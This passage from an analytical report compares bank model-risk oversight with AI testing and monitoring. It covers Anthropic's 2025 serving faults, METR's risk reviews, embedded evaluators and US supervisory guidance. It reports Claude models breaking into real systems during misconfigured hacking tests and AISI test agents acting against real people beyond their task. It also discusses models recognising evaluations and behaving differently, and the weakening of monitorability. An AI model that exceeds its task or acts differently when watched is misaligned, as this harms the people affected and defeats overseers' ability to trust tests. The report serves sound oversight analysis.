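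The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

More customers met the fault than these percentages suggest. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a 1 per cent chance of misrouting per request gives someone who sends 36 requests a 30 per cent chance of at least one error. Some people were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an earlier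 status notice that referred to "a small percentage" of requests. That was fair for most of August, but a customer reading it could easily have underestimated the problem.

The third fault dated back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut failed only with certain batch sizes and model settings, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Switching on debugging tools could also make the fault appear or disappear.

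Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it normally tries changes on small groups first. These checks missed the faults partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score hardly moves. Customers noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but their reports looked much like the usual complaints until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine server change.

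A bank would probably not have done better with a regression test. In the 300-case release check, a healthy assistant fails about 15 cases, and 22 failures raise an alarm. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, only two or three of the 300 would reach the wrong server. Even if all those answers failed, the check would raise an alarm only about 15 per cent of the time. During the worst hour, some 48 cases would be misrouted, and the check would probably catch the fault if a quarter of those answers were bad. But the bank would have had to run the check at the right time, and a test that sends all its questions in one conversation might reach only a healthy server.

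The main failure was in monitoring, followed closely by change control. A traditional review would probably have approved the server change of 29 August as routine, since it altered neither the model nor its method. It might have caught the removal of the workaround, because a reviewer could have asked to repeat the test that had justified it, though a fault that depends on batch size is easy to miss. The change log would have been the most useful part of a traditional review. Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes, and a dated list of changes beside a daily count of complaints would have given investigators somewhere to start.

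Anthropic has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

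The account also shows that a model's answers can get worse under the same name without any new weights, a question the prompt-repetition experiments left open. The effect depends on the service through which a customer reaches the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. Neither service had the other two faults. A bank that validated Sonnet 4 through Google and then moved to Anthropic's own service in late August would have received lower-quality answers from the same model.

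### Misconfigured tests in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This was a similar release problem, but OpenAI described it in a changelog entry, which is much less informative than a postmortem. That month, Anthropic published a fuller account of a different kind of failure, which happened in its testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A traditional reviewer would have a good chance of catching this error, because checking that a test environment is sealed does not require understanding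 how the model behaves.

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one. The company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of test sessions, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, staff gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, came across a set that the search had not covered, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious.

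During a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused tests. Safety inspectors would recognise this process of stopping, correcting and restarting, and it seems to suit AI testing well enough.

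### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

While preparing for an outside reviewer, Anthropic had found something that its own search missed. By then, METR had been reviewing the company's risk assessments for about a year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published a review by METR alongside the report.

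By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as low instead of very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at doing serious harm covertly. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect everything a model does. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, according to the report, monitoring and other safeguards would probably, or at least possibly, prevent the harm.

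In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

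METR agreed because the model's ability was limited, so its verdict will no longer hold once a more capable model arrives. A verdict based on strong safeguards might have carried over to the next model, at least provisionally. The doubt about Anthropic's methods also makes the low rating weaker evidence of low risk. Suppose the methods would give a low rating to 95 per cent of low-risk models and 60 per cent of the others. A low rating would then multiply the odds that a model is low-risk by only 1.6. These percentages are invented, but any method that often misses high risk has this weakness.

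The review was also relatively lightweight, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic shared a large amount of unpublished data for a second, deeper review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR was disagreeing with Anthropic on a substantive point where the company had set the rule and applied it to itself. A bank's validation team exists to raise this kind of objection.

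Both reviews cover the models that existed on 15 July 2026, but METR did not publish them until 20 October and 5 November. Between July and 20 October, Anthropic released five more models to all its customers, although it may already have been using some of them internally when the assessment period ended. Outside testers are also short of time before releases. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time to study new models (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

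Reviewers can deal with frequent releases by assessing a period instead of a version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. A conclusion about how a company uses and supervises its agents can be more likely to remain valid after a new release than a conclusion about one set of weights, provided that the new model isn't much more capable. Bank examiners likewise review both a bank's models and how the bank manages them.

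### When a model suspects a test

METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods largely concern whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Approval by testing depends on this, because a validator observes a sample of behaviour and assumes the rest will be similar. That assumption is safe for a credit scorecard, which cannot distinguish a validator's test applicant from a real customer. However, a language model can often detect from an artificial story or an unlikely set of files that a situation may be staged.

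Models' suspicion that they are being tested shows up in the reasoning text that many of them write before they answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the model considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model never misbehaves when it identifies a trial as a possible test, and testers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 trials. If it identified 96 per cent of them as possible tests, only the other 120 show how it behaves when it does not. Those 120 trials support only a failure rate below 1 in 40, whereas 3,000 such trials would support one below 1 in 1,000. Reaching that lower bound would take 75,000 trials in total, or more realistic tests.

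That is the worst case, and the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is close to it. A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and may behave as usual even if it does believe it. The figure would also matter little if the model raised the same suspicion just as often during real work, because the tests would then still resemble use. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the share of trials in which it suspected nothing could be below 4 per cent. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

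The problem is probably minor for the bank's assistant. A wrong answer about overdraft fees is usually a plain mistake, and a model that detects signs of a test still has no obvious way to avoid mistakes it can't recognize. The danger is greater for agents with access to money or customer records, where the validator wants to know how the system would act if it detected no signs of being watched.

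Companies can rely less on approval before release and more on monitoring the system in use. They commonly have a second AI model read an agent's actions and reasoning and stop it before it does harm. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The two main parts of oversight, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, may therefore be weakening together for the most capable models.

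### Reviewers inside the companies

If tests can mislead, it helps evaluators to see how a company trained a model, what its monitors flagged and what its staff worry about. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, citing as a precedent the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge.

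Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team on 15 October and likened it to resident bank examiners. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so someone independent should see it and report on it. It said evaluators should have the right expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it. The team consists of six METR employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks in the office and access to internal tools. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) writes that the main change from the earlier reviews is that Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

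OpenAI's version, which it set out a month later in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. It has four partners, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and intends to test the company's monitoring again.
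- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

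Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

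Von Arx's point about blind spots is persuasive. The best evidence against the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a few testers' feeling that something was off. An outside reviewer who saw only the test scores would have had no reason to object.

### How they compare with bank examiners

Examiners at the largest American banks work for a government agency, often from offices inside the bank. The new reviewers have similar daily access, but the two arrangements differ in who is in charge.

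| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | Anthropic's agreement | OpenAI's agreement |
| Extent of access | The bank's books, records and staff | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records |
| Who chooses the reviewers | The agency | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
| Public reports | Findings are generally confidential | Yes, subject to narrow redactions | Yes, subject to redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
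| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | None | None |

A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and if it ignores them, their agency can fine it or order it to stop a practice. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

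Gyges is plainly right about authority, and the October terms did not change that. The charge of closeness is harder to assess. METR has publicly doubted Anthropic's evidence and suggested that the company might have failed to notice its own threshold being crossed, which is some evidence of independence. Team size is a real constraint. Six people each reading one record a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 12 working years to read the 9.2 million records that Anthropic flagged in its search. They will have to depend on AI tools, quite possibly the developer's own.

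Unlike bank examiners, the new reviewers may tell the public what they found, but redactions can make this freedom less valuable. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from competitors. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR says that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations. Publication may also be delayed. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable for a security hole but less so for a finding that customers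 need when deciding whether to use a model.

Secrecy causes less trouble in banking because examiners can check a bank against established rules and measures, such as its capital or its count of backtesting exceptions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, and that standards will not develop if outsiders have to rely on judgements they can't examine. That seems right for catastrophic risk, but it applies much less to ordinary reliability, where a bank can count wrong answers about fees and an auditor can repeat the count.

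However, OpenAI's four pilots cover alignment, safeguards and the monitoring of training, and METR's work at Anthropic covers severe risks. The embedded reviewers are not there to assess ordinary reliability, so a fault that sends 0.8 per cent of a bank's requests to the wrong servers would fall outside their work. The bank would have to find it by measuring its own assistant's performance.

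## What practitioners report about monitoring deployed AI

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system after it enters real use, as a bank does when it measures its own assistant's performance. The fullest account of why this is difficult is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). It collects the views of people who build, use and study AI.

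### Three workshops and 87 papers

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were by invitation, one for 33 people from federal agencies and the other for 26 outside experts. The third, for a consortium that NIST runs, had 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues thank about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies. Elsewhere they put attendance at "over 250", while the three workshop figures add up to 216, but the difference hardly matters for this kind of evidence.

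Attendees described what they monitor, what they would like to monitor and what prevents them. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are close but not exact. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme. The team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers released by June 2025, which it found through searches, reference lists and attendees' suggestions.

Many of the contributors were not deployers. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms (they could choose more than one role). Workshops like these are a good way to discover what kinds of difficulty exist, but they can't show how common each one is. Some of the obstacles in the report are based on only one or two remarks.

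### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples here come from the statements they chose to illustrate each one.

| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting that a model has become stale |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Speed on given hardware, and downtime |
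| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Joint performance of people and AI over time |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Whether a model tries to undermine its monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Whether people keep to the model company's acceptable use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Side effects of the system's use |

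The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted requests, an operational fault that customers experienced as worse answers. A bank that tracked only speed and downtime would probably have missed it.

Operational and compliance monitoring each made up a small share of the workshop statements and the literature. On compliance, people mostly discussed what to monitor, whereas on functionality they mostly wanted to know how to monitor it. Rao and colleagues list only two obstacles specific to compliance: organisations rarely check whether users break the terms of service, and the rules are complicated, keep changing and differ between countries.

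Traditional oversight may still cause many problems despite the low count. Much of a bank's risk work, such as checking that an approved model still performs well, falls under functionality in this scheme. The count also depends on who attended, and none of the four roles that Rao and colleagues list for the largest workshop is in risk, compliance or audit.

### What gets in the way

Because outputs vary, organisations find it hard to say what normal performance looks like. Attendees asked whether anyone had set a baseline, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. One called measuring uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". This is mostly a complaint that organisations don't take the measurements, since a bank can estimate random variation by repeating its test questions. Finding correct answers to compare the outputs with is harder. Dolin and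 colleagues, whom the report cites, write that such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The bank's assistant has the same difficulty.

Attendees also wanted standards they could trust. They said it was often unclear what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and what to do once a tool flagged an anomaly. Different uses need different measures, which makes a common standard hard to write. The report also cites Kemell and colleagues, who suggest that useful methods may already exist in research that is not labelled as AI research.

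Banking practice partly supports that suggestion. Attendees asked who should monitor, who should fix the problems monitoring finds, and how monitoring differs from an audit. Banks already divide this work among their three lines of defence, and the Basel Committee's zones link each level of alarm to a response, so these questions are open mainly for organisations without such a framework. The older rules help much less with how often to check an assistant or how to grade its answers.

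A provider's model is largely hidden from the organisations that use it. One attendee spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and another said users of outside applications can't see what happens to their data. The report cites an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A bank can count wrong answers about fees without training data, so this obstacle limits its ability to explain a fault more than its ability to detect one.

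Providers lack information too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the deployer tells it. Both sides may have good reasons to withhold records. A bank's conversation logs contain personal data that the bank may not be free to share, while a provider wants to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits.

The evidence that vendors' release schedules are an obstacle comes mainly from one attendee, who described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of making sure that new features can be monitored and comply with policy before anyone uses them. The attendee seems to mean a software supplier adding an AI feature to a product that an organisation already owns, so the remark is not direct evidence about silent updates to a model. But both kinds of change affect change control in a similar way, because the vendor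 decides when the change arrives.

Slow internal procedures add to the problem. Another attendee complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the full rules on research with people. If approval takes that long, the organisation can't keep up with even quarterly releases, though it could close part of the gap by making its own decisions faster.

### What British financial firms report

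The best recent survey of regulated firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. The survey closed on 31 July 2026, and the results appeared on 26 October. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) relayed an invitation to all firms to take part, so the respondents largely selected themselves. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 firms that replied completed the full questionnaire.

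Of those 105 firms, 94 per cent had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. Both are basic parts of traditional oversight, so the result suggests that many firms have not applied traditional methods, rather than that those methods fail. The LinkedIn poll of finance professionals suggests the same.

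Some of these firms may not need much monitoring, because the agents they used most were for office productivity and coding, and only 16 per cent used agents to communicate automatically with customers. The answers also depend on how firms understood the question. One firm might count a daily check of response times as ongoing monitoring, while another might count only a graded sample of outputs. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample, a result of about half would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

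Firms categorised autonomy more specifically, distinguishing agents that support decisions, agents that act within set rules, agents that need human approval for certain actions, and agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time. Although 80 per cent of firms had deployed some kind of agent, only 2 per cent had deployed the last kind.

The survey more strongly supports the complaint about hidden models. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53 per cent of those that firms considered highly material. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. It adds that 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Such a firm would probably struggle to challenge a supplier's claim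 that an update was harmless.

The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the scope limit comparisons between editions of the survey. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the previous survey, in 2024, covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. That answer concerned the AI they used in general, while the 24 per cent figure concerns outside systems.

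Firms don't necessarily think these difficulties call for new rules. In late 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, held discussions with banks and insurers, which it supervises. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI. These firms know their own operations well, but they also have an interest in avoiding new obligations.

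The industry may worry more about data privacy than about variable outputs. In a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 73 per cent of respondents named data privacy and protection as a risk, more than named any other. Unreliable outputs and opaque models were also among the leading concerns, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. Protecting privacy can conflict with checking reliability, because the most direct way to find wrong answers is to read customers' conversations.

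### Whether human reviewers can keep up

The NIST report lists the difficulty of scaling human review as a barrier but offers little evidence for it, and nobody at the workshops presented a measurement. Attendees asked how to combine human checking with AI judges, and the report quotes a paper in which Yampolskiy writes that people "may not be able to keep up" with fast, complex systems.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured something similar at a mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to double their output with AI within a year. From January 2024 to April 2026, the researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging.

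| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. By these figures, about nine times as many changes as before received no human review. Human review therefore fell behind at this company, which filled much of the gap with AI reviewers.

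The drop in human review did not lead to more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, as a share of all changes. That share even fell slightly. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a fair reading, but reverts are an imperfect measure of it:

- Somebody has to notice a fault and then undo the change instead of repairing it with another one. In the researchers' estimates, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.
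- A stable share can hide a growing total. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, so users may have encountered more faulty changes than before.
- Some damage takes a long time to appear. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for a year, and nobody will revert it in the meantime.

The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. Its experience still counts against the claim that quality collapses as soon as people stop reading everything. Reviewers had approved half of all pull requests without comment even before the increase, so some of the lost review may have caught few problems.

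Code review is an imperfect analogy for monitoring an assistant. A reviewer sees a code change before it takes effect, automated tests can often show whether it works, and the company can undo it afterwards. The bank's assistant answers customers immediately. A customer may act on a wrong answer, and the bank may never hear about it.

The analogy also makes human monitoring look harder than it needs to be. Code reviewers are supposed to look at every change, but a bank can monitor its assistant by checking a random sample of conversations. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and an expert needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 8,300 hours, or the work of some 50 full-time employees. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 25 hours, and a sample of that size would estimate the failure rate about as precisely for a million conversations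 as for 100,000.

Human review therefore scales reasonably well for measuring common errors, but not for measuring rare ones, and it scales badly for approving every answer or action in advance. Some regulators have similar doubts about constant human approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider it more important than such approval that firms keep overall accountability.

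### Obstacles are not failure rates

The workshops and surveys collected people's accounts of their practices and difficulties, so they don't show how often monitoring misses a harmful change or how often traditional oversight fails to prevent one. The adverse event reports on medical devices can't supply a failure rate either.

The number of complaints is a poor substitute. An organisation that has never tried to detect drift won't report that drift is hard to detect, so those with the best monitoring may well report the most obstacles. There are signs of this problem in the British survey. Only 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of outside systems, but DIGIT reports that 34 per cent named limited transparency as a constraint on using them. Unless the two questions had very different respondents, many firms lack a deep understanding of these systems and don't see their opacity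 as an obstacle.

Supervisors can learn more than surveys reveal because they can inspect a firm's records. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws partly on supervisory work for its examples of good and poor practice. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* refers to failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 financial companies. These findings are closer to evidence of failure than survey answers are, but "failings" could include both missing documents and harmed customers. A more informative survey would ask each firm how many changes to its providers' models it detected in the past year, how many made answers worse, and whether staff or customers noticed first.

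## How bank supervisors changed their rules on models

In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main text on models and left generative and agentic AI out of the new one. In November, one of them gave its examiners a separate guide to AI. These changes may show where the supervisors thought the old rules fitted badly. But the supervisors also had reasons that had little to do with how AI behaves, so the changes are mixed evidence about whether the old methods suit it.

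### The April guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew SR 11-7 and issued a replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The replacement leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC's only stated reason is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it does not claim that banks can't validate them.

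The exclusion changed little for the bank's assistant, which was already outside SR 11-7's definition of a model because it doesn't produce numbers. It matters more for a language model that reads loan applications and returns a probability of default. Under the 2011 definition, that system was a model and needed validation before use. It is now out of scope because of the technology it uses, even if it does the same job as a credit scorecard.

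Banks still have to control such systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes a footnote of SR 26-2 in which the agencies say they expect each bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The 2011 footnote on qualitative tools called for a rigorous control process, so the new wording leaves more to the bank.

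The agencies relaxed the rules for ordinary models at the same time:

- The new definition covers only complex quantitative methods. It leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.
- The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually large exposure to model risk.
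- Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.
- The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also lists simpler expectations for how banks validate vendors' models.

These changes also apply to credit scorecards, for which traditional validation works well. The agencies were evidently trying to reduce the burden of model risk management in general, so the AI exclusion is weaker evidence of a technical problem. They may also have had a legal motive. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. That would give the agencies a good reason to stress that the new text is not binding.

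In April, the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future". It would invite public comments on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular. There was no sign of it by early December, more than seven months later. Any new guidance based on those comments would take longer still.

### Questions without a rulebook

Examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, without waiting for new guidance, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top American regulators were questioning banks about advanced models by October. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence,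 and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Most of these questions concern security and control, so they provide little evidence about whether supervisors still trust validation.

In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors' methods needed to keep pace with AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. In July, she called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses, Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*.

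State regulators were the first to produce a practical guide. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, many of them well below the $30 billion threshold in April's federal guidance. The state guide therefore reaches banks that the federal guidance was not mainly meant for. Like the federal agencies, the states left the use of their guide to the examiner's discretion.

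A week later, some state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and asked for binding action. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their request with the federal agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for the technologies that the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term does not refer to machines that surpass human intelligence. Because the April guidance still covers other kinds of AI, the new framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the document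 and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Some components belong to more than one pillar. The last column of the table shows the nearest equivalent in the traditional cycle.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Nearest equivalent in SR 11-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | The stated use in the inventory |
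| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | More scrutiny for more important models |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Validation, change control and limits on use |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who is accountable | Monitoring and the three lines of defence |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | A contingency plan for losing a vendor's model |
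| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and internal audit |

Supervisors have kept most of the traditional cycle and expanded their expectations for resilience the most. Under SR 11-7, they expected a bank to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. The OCC now also wants examiners to consider whether the bank can detect, contain and repair the damage when an AI system fails. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may test these arrangements in advance for its more autonomous or consequential systems. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of AI.

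This emphasis makes sense if approval can't catch every fault. A bank that had validated its model perfectly before Anthropic's server faults of August 2025 would still have needed a way to notice the decline and switch to something else.

### Validation that varies with the use

The clearest acknowledgement of a poor fit is in the component on model risk management. The OCC thinks some of the established principles remain useful for generative and agentic AI. But according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk management work to the potential consequences, the rate of change, nondeterminism, and any reliance on models that a third party supplies or that are continuously updated.

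Apart from consequences, these correspond to unstated assumptions behind SR 11-7: slow change, repeatable behaviour and access to the design. The OCC has therefore identified much the same weak points as the critics, but it treats them as reasons to adjust validation rather than abandon it.

For the bank's assistant, the adjustments might work as follows:

- If each version lasts about ten weeks, the bank could run a short test before each release and save the full validation for larger changes.
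- Because answers vary, it could repeat some questions and set its pass mark as a maximum failure rate, without requiring the wording to match.
- Because the provider controls the model, it could rerun the test on fixed dates as well as after announced updates.

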